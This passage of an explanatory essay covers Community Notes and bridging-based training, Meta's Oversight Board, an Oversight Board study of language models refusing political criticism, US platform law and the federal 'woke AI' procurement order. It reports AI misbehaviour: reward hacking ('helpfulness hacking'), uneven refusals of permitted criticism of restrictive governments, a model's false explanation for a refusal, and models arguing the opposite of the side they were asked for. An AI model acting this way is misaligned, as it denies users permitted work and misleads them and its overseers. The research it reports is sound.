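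In countries that punish dissent, contributors could be in danger if their identities leaked. The board wanted Meta to leave such countries out of the first rollout until it could show that its privacy protections worked. Meta's test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, where governments have jailed critics. People there can already sign up to write notes, though Meta isn't publishing any yet.

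The board had little direct evidence about Meta's system. Meta gave it some general figures in confidence, but the board had to rely mostly on research about X, whose users and viral posts differ from Facebook's. The board's warnings about languages and conflict fit what researchers have measured on X. The danger to minorities is plausible, but so far the case for it rests on one set of examples and on reasoning from how the formula works.

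### Using agreement to train a model

An assistant's developer could use bridging to grade answers by whether people from opposing camps both find them helpful. The developer could also use it to train the model to produce more such answers.

Li, De and colleagues proposed the second use in 2025. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually use a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people like and scores the chatbot's attempts. They then adjust the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. In the paper's version, *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, the reward model predicts how several types of rater would each rate a new note. The developer puts those predicted ratings into the bridging formula to calculate the note's expected score iₙ, which is used as the reward.

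The Community Writer already applies much of this idea. X gave one of its Grok models extra training on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful, and trained another to predict whether a note will be displayed. The results suggest that a model can learn to win agreement. About 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that were eventually displayed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. But these figures describe the whole system, including its filters, so they don't show how much the training contributed. Miller and colleagues measured the notes' approval, speed and views, but not their accuracy.

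Bridging could make assistants less sycophantic, because an answer that flattered one side would score lower if people from the other camp also graded it. Li and colleagues make the related argument that personal AI agents may tailor everything to a user's existing beliefs, whereas bridging favours information that people with different views accept.

But an assistant can't stay silent when raters disagree, as X can, so training it on agreement would also shape its answers on the subjects where raters agree least. People also rate every note before the public sees it, and Li and colleagues rely on those ratings to keep AI writers in check, but nobody rates an assistant's private answer before the user reads it. The training would therefore have to be right in advance. If an organized group had distorted the ratings used for training, the damage could reach every conversation on the subject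 instead of a single post.

### Agreement is not truth

The most serious objection to bridging is that opposing camps can agree on something false or reject something true. Supporters of bridging can point to the notes that pass. Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines on X and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues. That is impressive for such a bitterly disputed subject, but it makes sense because people who distrust each other will look for mistakes in a note that hurts their side.

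That accuracy applies only to the notes on display, mostly from a time when people wrote them all. Raters also turned down many accurate notes. Agreement across camps is therefore fairly good evidence that a note is sound, but a lack of agreement is poor evidence that it is wrong. A system that can stay silent can tolerate this imbalance by publishing only the notes that pass, though it loses the accurate ones that don't.

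In training, the imbalance would do more harm, because the model learns from low scores as well as high ones. Suppose someone asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism. One answer says plainly that they don't, and 90% of one camp and 30% of the other find it helpful. A second answer says that researchers have studied the question and that worried parents should talk to a doctor, and 70% of each camp find it helpful. If both camps count equally, the evasive answer scores 70% and the plain one 60%. Training on those scores would teach the model to answer a settled question vaguely or with false balance.

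Li and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for high ratings could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also settle into a bland style designed to offend nobody. They suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores to counter the blandness, and having one AI attack a note while another defends it to help raters catch errors. The paper doesn't test either proposal. Li and Bakker's results give some reason for concern about helpfulness hacking, since raters preferred the AI notes' sources and tone but didn't find fewer mistakes in them.

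The objection is weaker for value questions, where an assistant can't be graded on reaching the right verdict. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty can still each judge whether an answer describes their position fairly, and if both say it does, the answer has passed about the best test available. For open questions, agreement could show that both sides accept an account of what is still unknown, but they might also share an overconfident guess.

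Developers could also use bridging on settled questions if they first discarded answers that contradict the evidence, then used agreement to choose among the rest. In the vaccine example, this would rule out the evasive answer and teach the model which plain statement of the facts puts off the fewest doubters. Someone would still have to decide what the evidence shows, and Meta adopted notes partly to avoid that decision.

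## Independent review of contested decisions

Whoever decides what the evidence shows will be accused of bias, especially a company judging disputes about its own product. Meta created the Oversight Board so that people outside the company would make some of its hardest moderation decisions.

### How the Oversight Board works

When Facebook finished the board's charter in September 2019, Zuckerberg said the board's rulings would bind the company even if he disagreed with them, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back, and trustees who are separate from the company decide how to spend it.

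Facebook chose the board's first co-chairs, who then picked the other founding members together with the company. The board now finds its own new members, and the trustees appoint them for three-year terms, renewable twice. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for how they decided a case. The board currently has 20 members.

A user whose appeal to Meta has failed can take the case to the board, whether Meta removed their post or left up a post they had reported. Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a few that it considers difficult and important. A panel of five members drafts each ruling, and a majority of the whole board has to approve it.

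Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the board, described its method in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026), a podcast with the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Kate Klonick. The board asks whether Meta applied its own rules correctly, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law. Yoshino compared this to how a court interprets a statute and then checks it against a constitution.

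The board's ruling binds Meta only on whether the post stays up. The board can add recommendations about Meta's rules, which the company must answer publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to follow. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and Meta complied. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta declined. Meta can also ask the board for an advisory opinion on a general policy, as it did about Community Notes.

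### How much Meta carries out

The board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. According to Yoshino, Meta has obeyed every order to remove or restore a post. Its record on recommendations is harder to measure because the published figures include unfinished work. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74% of them as implemented or in progress, and the board asks Meta for proof before it counts one as implemented. But the 74% also includes recommendations that Meta says describe work it already does, according to *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

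An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations. Meta marked 21 as complete, though some of those were only partly done. The board had asked Meta to publish how many accounts it restricts, and why, for each region and country. Meta published figures for the European Union, where the law requires them, and closed the recommendation. The board had also asked for research on whether penalties deter people who repeatedly post misinformation, with a public summary of the results. Meta closed that recommendation too, citing policy updates and unspecified internal work.

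### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while rioters occupied the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and a written statement that praised them and repeated the claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed both and blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", and two weeks later it referred the case to the board.

The board ruled on 5 May. It agreed that the posts had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the danger of further violence justified suspending the account. But Facebook's written rules allowed it to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. They did not provide for a suspension with no end date and no conditions for lifting it, a penalty the board called "indeterminate and standardless".

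The Oversight Board also refused to choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to decide on one, using rules that would apply to any user. In June Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, counted from January, and published a scale of penalties for public figures who encourage unrest. It restored his account in early 2023.

The board objected that nobody, including Trump, could have known from the rules what the penalty would be or how it might end. It did not settle whether Trump belonged on Facebook, as some people had wanted. Users who disagreed about Trump could still accept that reasoning, which made it useful in a case where half the country would have rejected either verdict.

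### Covid-19 rules with an end date

In July 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing false claims about Covid-19 or switch to labels, demotion and fact-checks. By then its list of banned claims had about 80 entries.

The board answered in April 2023 that Meta could keep removing claims likely to cause imminent physical harm while the World Health Organization's declared emergency lasted. It accepted this because Meta had insisted on a single policy for the whole world. The board said that in the meantime Meta should re-examine each of the 80 claims, consult more widely, and repeat the review regularly. The WHO ended the emergency two weeks later, and in June Meta dropped the rules except in countries that still had their own declared emergency.

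The two conditions deal with different problems. A false claim can become less dangerous when an emergency ends, but it is still false. Periodic review checks whether the evidence still supports calling the claim false. Facebook's ban on claims that Covid-19 was "man-made" had no such check. The ban lasted three and a half months, and regular reviews might not have ended it sooner, but Facebook would have had to keep justifying it.

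The board also recommended that Meta publish how often governments asked it to review posts under its health misinformation rules, broken down by country and agency. Meta marked that recommendation complete without publishing the breakdown, pointing instead to its existing reports and case studies.

### The criticisms and the board's replies

Meta is the board's only funder. The trust protects what Meta has already paid, but the company still decides whether to pay more, which gives the board some reason not to anger it. Yoshino conceded that if the board were starting today, it should not depend on a single company.

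The board hoped to work for other platforms. Klonick said that staff at several platforms had considered setting up oversight boards, but the companies' reputations were not bad enough to make it seem necessary. Yoshino added that rivals saw the board as under Meta's control, and that they could read its published opinions for free.

A more practical complaint is that the board is slow. The Trump ruling took three and a half months, and the Covid-19 opinion took nine. The board accepted Meta's request about Community Notes in November 2025 and answered in March 2026. Most viral posts stop spreading within days. Since 2023 the board has had a procedure for deciding urgent cases within 30 days, but it rarely uses it.

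The board also hears very few cases. Klonick guessed that it takes about one in 100,000, if that, but she thinks it is misguided to criticize the board for this. She argues that many disputed decisions are simple errors, which Meta reverses once somebody points them out, and that the board does more good by changing the rules that affect everybody. Yoshino agreed that the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings. For instance, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the board took up an altered video of President Biden.

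This answers the complaint about numbers well, but it rests the board's value on its recommendations, which Meta can ignore. The recommendations also have not prevented repeated mistakes. In October 2026, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the board complained of recurring failures around elections. Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

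Finally, the board can order Meta to restore a post but cannot order it to show the post to users. Ranking largely determines how many people see a falsehood, and the board can only ask questions and make recommendations about ranking. In the Trump case, the board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook left seven unanswered, including one about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

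### Ten language models and political criticism

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published its first study of AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It tested whether models are less willing to criticize governments that punish their critics. The study covered five "restrictive" places, which actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

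Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. In each place, each prompt named one of four targets: an office, a named leader, a governing institution or the government as a whole.

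In March 2026, the researchers sent every combination five times to each of ten models from six companies, 14,000 requests in all. They received 13,524 answers and lost the rest to technical faults. Software labeled each answer as compliance or refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. An answer that avoided the task, such as a limerick containing no criticism, counted as a refusal.

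On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the models, using the study's short names for them.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
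| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

So the gap isn't an inevitable result of how language models work. Two of Google's models, released under similar names, behaved quite differently.

Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's president included the false claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. A model's explanation for a refusal isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but users may well believe it.

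Taiwan complicates the explanation because its law protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. The models may have learned to avoid subjects that seem politically sensitive, which would include both Taiwan's status and the Thai monarchy.

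For the other prompts, refusal rates hardly varied by place. The models declined 41% of the opinion questions in both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers that said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. It is sensible to warn a person in Riyadh that protesting could lead to arrest, but that risk doesn't mean there is nothing to protest about. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, gave answers favourable to the Chinese authorities every time it expressed an opinion on them.

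The study can't show what caused the differences. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all have contributed. A separate study published in Nature in May 2026 supports the training data explanation. According to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), it found that American models give answers closer to official positions in languages where governments shape much of the available text. ChatGPT told the researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition. The board's researchers used only English, so they couldn't test for this effect.

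The study has other limits. Its main finding comes from two prompts and ten places, and although the difference is statistically significant, its size is very uncertain. The researchers used developer interfaces, turned off the cloud providers' extra filters, and instructed the models to follow the user's request exactly, so a person using an ordinary chatbot could get different results. One table also seems to assign some figures to the wrong models, because those figures contradict the rates in the text.

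The board has an interest in showing that AI companies need outside review, and Meta funds its work. But Meta had no part in the study, and its Llama model was among those with a wide gap.

The board asked AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Several companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the findings, Tang reported. The board has no formal way to influence these companies, and no company besides Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

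### A board for AI companies

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call on AI companies to set up similar bodies, with irrevocable funding and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms. These bodies would publish their decisions with reasons. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. Reviewers would judge the company by standards it couldn't change whenever they became inconvenient. The board repeated the call for outside review that October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

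Yoshino and Lemos contrast their plan with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. They call the trust innovative, but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it. The trust also differs from their plan because it helps choose the people who run the company, and users can't appeal a bad answer to it.

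The safeguards for members should work equally well at an AI company, because they protect reviewers from the people paying them, whatever the subject. The standards are harder to transfer, because human rights law offers plenty of guidance on whether a model should help someone write a protest flyer but none on which studies of the death penalty to believe. Meta's board seldom has to decide what is true either. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), it ordered the removal of a faked video because of hate speech against refugees. Reviewers of factual answers would need subject experts and a rule for weighing evidence, as well as lawyers.

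A ruling on a single answer would also mean much less than a ruling on a post, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five identical requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, so whether a user had grounds for complaint was partly luck. If an assistant gets a question wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer would have to ask that question about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Yet if a million people asked the same question, about 20,000 would get a wrong answer.

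Private chats make such errors harder to find. Anyone who sees a false post can report it, but usually only the user sees an assistant's answer, and they may have no reason to doubt a false one. People are also unlikely to complain about an answer that flatters their views. A board that relied on appeals would mostly hear from people who disliked their answers, including many who had been told the truth.

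The board also could not put much right afterwards. When Meta restores a post, its readers can see it again, but ordering a new answer for one user does nothing for the others who asked. This matters less if Yoshino is right that the Oversight Board has achieved more through recommendations than through rulings. But an AI board would then depend almost entirely on the company's willingness to act on advice, and Meta's "complete" recommendations show the risk of that. The AI board's reviewers would need to define in advance what counts as carrying out each recommendation, and to check the results themselves.

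### What reviewers could examine instead

The nearest equivalent of Meta's rules is the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Reviewers could check whether a written rule supports what the company does, as the board did in the Trump case. Claude Sonnet 4's supposed ban on criticizing any political figure would fail that test. If a developer tells its model to treat a disputed claim as settled, reviewers could ask for the evidence behind the instruction and a date for reconsidering it, as the board did with the 80 claims about Covid-19. The declared emergency is a less useful precedent, because an assistant should still give the right answer about a vaccine after an epidemic ends.

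A specification describes only what the developer intends, so reviewers would also have to sample answers. The July study is a reasonable template. It used matched questions about different countries and repeated each one, which exposed a pattern that no single refusal could have revealed. Reviewers should choose the questions themselves and test the product that people use. They would still miss errors that appear only in long conversations or with unusual wording. To find those, they would need real chats, with names and other personal details removed and preferably with the users' consent.

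Developers could also keep a log of corrections for reviewers to inspect. Each entry would record the question, the old answer, the new one, the date and the reason for the change. If Facebook's ban on claims that Covid-19 was "man-made" had been an instruction to a chatbot, such a log would have shown when the company gave and withdrew the instruction, and therefore how long users received the wrong answer. However, a log contains only the mistakes that the company has noticed, so a short one could mean that the model makes few mistakes or that the developer overlooks them.

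Complaints can help fill that gap if reviewers group them by subject instead of judging them one at a time. Fifty complaints about the same answer on voter registration would be a reason to test the assistant on that question several hundred times. Reviewers would use the test results, not the number of complaints, to decide whether the answer was wrong. Otherwise an organized campaign could get a true answer changed by objecting to it often enough.

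Some of this work can be done without an oversight board. A proposal that Just Security published in March 2026 would have university laboratories, watchdog groups and user councils share the job with oversight boards. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can sample its answers, as the July study did without the companies' help. But only the developer holds the correction log, the complaints, the real chats and any unpublished instructions to the model, and outsiders can see them only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

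## Neutrality, responsibility and outside pressure

Calling an answer biased assumes some idea of a fair one. Platforms and their critics argued about that idea for years before chatbots arrived, disagreeing about whether a company should judge truth at all and who was influencing it when it did.

### The argument over "arbiters of truth"

After the 2016 US election, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook must be "extremely cautious about becoming arbiters of truth ourselves". In May 2020, after Twitter attached a fact-check to President Trump's tweets about postal voting, he told Fox News that Facebook shouldn't be the arbiter of everything people say online. In January 2025, he compared fact-checking to "something out of like, you know, 1984" in a podcast interview quoted in *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*.

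The best argument for this view is that a company that hosts much of a country's political conversation can mistakenly suppress a true claim everywhere at once, and whoever later controls the company will have the same power. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff makes a related case about governments in *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023), arguing that they should mostly leave false speech for other people to answer. Uscinski and Butler (2013), whom *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites, object to fact-checkers' method because it forces a true-or-false verdict onto political statements that mix selected figures with values.

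The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is central to what platforms offer, not an occasional intrusion into an otherwise open space. Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) described how platform companies built rules, trained moderators and set up appeals, and came to govern speech without being accountable to users in the way a government is to voters. On this view, a company that declines to judge a post still affects what people believe if its software recommends the post to a million users.

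Ranking can favour a falsehood even if nobody at the company intends it to. If 2% of the people who see a true post comment on it, and 6% comment on a false one, a feed that ranks posts by comments will show the false post to more people.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Gillespie's argument shows that a platform can't avoid influencing what people see, but not that its staff are good at deciding what is true. Zuckerberg's caution is a reason for a platform to give few verdicts on what is true, even though its ranking of content still isn't neutral.

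### What American law settled

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted, so a person defamed on Facebook generally has to sue the author. The law also protects a platform that, in good faith, removes material it considers objectionable. A platform doesn't have to be neutral to keep these protections, although politicians often claim that it does.

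In 2021 Florida and Texas tried to impose neutrality through laws that restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Texas law also banned moderation based on viewpoint. The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). All nine justices agreed to send the cases back for more detailed analysis, so the Court did not decide whether the laws were constitutional. *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet* (Goldman, 2024) said a final answer was probably years away.

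Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless strongly supported the platforms. She treated choosing and arranging other people's posts as expression that the First Amendment protects, and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Four justices joined all of the opinion and a fifth joined part, according to AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*.

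Lawyers disagree about how far that protection goes. Kosseff thinks the Court reaffirmed the hands-off approach it has taken to online speech for nearly three decades. McBrien (2024), a counsel at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the opinion covers only curation that enforces a platform's own content rules. The majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, which favours McBrien's reading.

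In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided five days before *Moody*, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms to censor them. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of, as Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*.

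The ruling therefore left open whether the officials had broken the law. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them, but such coercion is hard to prove. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, argues that hidden pressure may now be impossible to challenge unless the companies themselves sue. Companies that want a government's goodwill have little reason to sue.

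Users of AI assistants would find it even harder to bring such a case. A person whose post disappears at least knows which post it was, while someone who gets a slanted answer usually doesn't know that an official asked for it or what the model would otherwise have written.

### When the company's model writes the answer

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a developer when its model composes a new answer, because the developer can't say that somebody else wrote it. The law covers information from "another information content provider", a term that includes anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the protection doesn't extend to content an AI composes, though the Court did not decide the point.

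In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A Federalist Society commentary describes First Amendment and Section 230 protections as "inversely related" in its title. By the same reasoning, a developer that claims an assistant's answers as its own protected speech would weaken any claim that Section 230 covers them.

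It is also uncertain whether those answers are protected speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a company that leaves its judgements to a language model has made an expressive choice. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that the chatbot's output was speech.

The worry about error and power applies to AI answers too, and probably more strongly than to posts, since one model may answer the same question for millions of people. But "let others decide" is no longer a complete policy, because the assistant has to write something. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nothing it writes can be perfectly neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another.

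The argument that an AI model cannot be politically neutral is partly philosophical. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even giving everyone a hearing puts tolerance ahead of other values. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, because the effects of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The argument is also technical, because the text a model learns from and the people who rate its answers have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still slant a particular answer.

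Even under these arguments, some answers can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. They judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control. None does well on all five. "Uniform neutrality", which means treating similar requests alike whoever makes them, comes closest. It falls short only on the user's control, because it rules out personalization.

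Some of the philosophical objections also matter less for facts than for values. Averaging two parties' claims about an election's vote count doesn't give the true count, and an assistant that reports the true count isn't biased just because that count helps one party.

### Four ways to answer

**State the evidence, whoever it favours.** This position holds that a user who asks a question deserves the answer. It is the only one of the four that reliably corrects a false belief about a vaccine. As with fact-checks, fair answers may still correct one party more often than the other. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information can differ by political viewpoint, so a model that gave each side equal space might have to include worse sources.

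The main objection is that the company still chooses the evidence. Facebook believed it was following the evidence when it banned claims that Covid-19 was man-made. A developer can reduce this risk by having the assistant cite its sources and state how sure researchers are, but that doesn't help with the parts of a question that evidence can't settle.

The best argument for presenting all sides comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will reach different but reasonable views about how to live. An assistant that describes those views respects the user's right to choose among them. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and an assistant that gives each the same space can create false balance on a settled question. Covering every side also makes answers long.

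Fisher and colleagues tested how models available in early 2025 handled this choice. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only about 75% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little. The researchers' answer key is also not neutral, because it treats the rights in the declaration as beyond debate, a value judgement to which few people would object.

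A company could let each user pick a conservative, liberal or other assistant, or rely on competing companies to offer them. Users would keep control, and no single company's outlook would reach everyone. Fisher and colleagues compare competition between companies to the "marketplace of ideas" in traditional media, but they note that most current models lean liberal, so the market doesn't yet offer much variety.

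The drawback is that people who choose a chatbot for its politics may also get different facts. In He and colleagues' experiment, most liberals and conservatives chose the chatbot on their own side, and one chatbot was less accurate than the other. Labelling the slant may not help enough, since research cited by Fisher and colleagues found that biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A more defensible version would let users choose which arguments they hear but give everyone the same facts.

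Models don't always follow even that limited choice. Greene and Shapiro tested this for a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). They turned news headlines into questions beginning with words such as "should", then told models which side to argue in a social media post. Neither GPT nor DeepSeek refused any request. But when told to argue "no" on questions covering 19 issues, both argued "yes" 22% of the time. When told to argue "yes", GPT argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. GPT tended to switch sides when told to argue against free speech, and DeepSeek did so when told to claim that China was destabilizing the Middle East. GPT-4o judged which side each post took, so some of these switches may be grading errors, but a count of refusals would have missed the problem.

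A company that doesn't want to influence elections can have its assistant decline questions about them. A refusal is easy to understand, and if the assistant refuses both sides equally, neither can complain of unequal treatment. But an assistant that avoids everything political might not tell voters where to register or members of a minority what their rights are. Partial answers can mislead users, as in an example from Fisher and colleagues where a user asks what share of the budget schools should get. If the assistant replies only with the current share, the user may take it as a recommendation.

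The four positions suit different questions, and a developer can combine them. An assistant could state the evidence on settled questions, explain what is unknown on open ones, describe the main positions on value questions, and decline to say whom it would vote for. The developer then has to decide which kind of question the user has asked. Fisher and colleagues admit that their decision tree does not handle "Is climate change caused by human activity?" well. An assistant that presented both sides of every politically controversial question would answer this one wrongly, because the evidence settles it.

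Sorting questions this way also gives outsiders a way to pressure the company. A politician who dislikes an answer can avoid having to refute the evidence by persuading the company to treat the question as a matter of opinion.

### Officials and the platforms

Pressure works when someone who wants a different answer controls something the company needs, such as a contract, protection from a lawsuit or permission to operate, or controls the company itself. The public can judge the pressure only if it can see both the demand and what changed afterwards.

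| Case | Who pushed | Lever | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 posts, 2021 | White House and health officials | Public criticism and talk of changing Section 230 | The speeches at once, many emails only years later |
| Meta's fact-checking, 2024–2025 | Donald Trump | Threats against Meta and Zuckerberg | The threats, but not how much they influenced Meta |
| Federal AI purchases, 2025–2026 | The president and federal agencies | Contracts | The order, guidance and contract terms |
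| Chatbots' rankings of Trump, 2025 | Missouri's attorney general | Consumer protection law | The letters to the companies |
| Elections and disinformation in Europe | The European Commission | Fines | The legal duties and companies' published risk reports |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | xAI and Elon Musk | Ownership | Some instructions, but not the training |

Between 2020 and 2022, a period spanning the Trump and Biden administrations, White House staff, the Surgeon General, the FBI and other agencies repeatedly contacted platforms about misinformation, sometimes in private, according to Midpage's *Murthy v. Missouri*. In July 2021 Biden said platforms were "killing people" with vaccine misinformation, and days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing Section 230.

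In an August 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden's officials had pressured Meta for months over Covid-19 posts, but that Meta had made the decisions to remove them itself. Both claims could be true, which makes such cases hard to judge. The platforms had begun restricting such posts for their own reasons, so a court can't assume that a demand caused every removal that followed it.

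The end of Meta's US fact-checking programme raises the same problem from the other political side. Trump said the change was probably a response to his threats. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* describes it as part of a strategy to win favour with conservative politicians and avoid regulation. That is plausible, but Zuckerberg had been uneasy about judging what is true since 2016, so the decision may also have been sincere.

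### The order on "woke AI"

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump barred federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech and accused the previous administration of coercing platforms. Six months later, he signed an executive order that used the government's purchasing power to influence what AI models write. At the signing, he said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

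The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

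Most developers would accept the first principle, and the order gives real reasons for concern, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. But DEI is the only ideology the order names as a danger, and its definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some questions about those concepts are factual. For example, researchers can measure whether employers call back equally qualified applicants of different races at different rates. A model that reported the results could satisfy the first principle, yet an official might think it broke the second.

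The order is milder in practice than its title suggests. It applies to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, this is "system transparency", which reveals a slant without removing it. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

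In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the model's instructions, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The guidance sets no passing score. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

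Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for examining existing contracts too weakly. That complaint about accountability is fair, but the alternative, having officials test the answers and decide which are ideological, would give them much more control over what a model writes.

The government's main purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), has since moved some way towards that alternative. Its March 2026 draft contract clause called DEI an "ideological dogma" and let the government suspend a model until the vendor fixed any problem, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It asked contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. The June draft required them to ensure it without that qualification, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised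 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. Technology companies objected to several parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).
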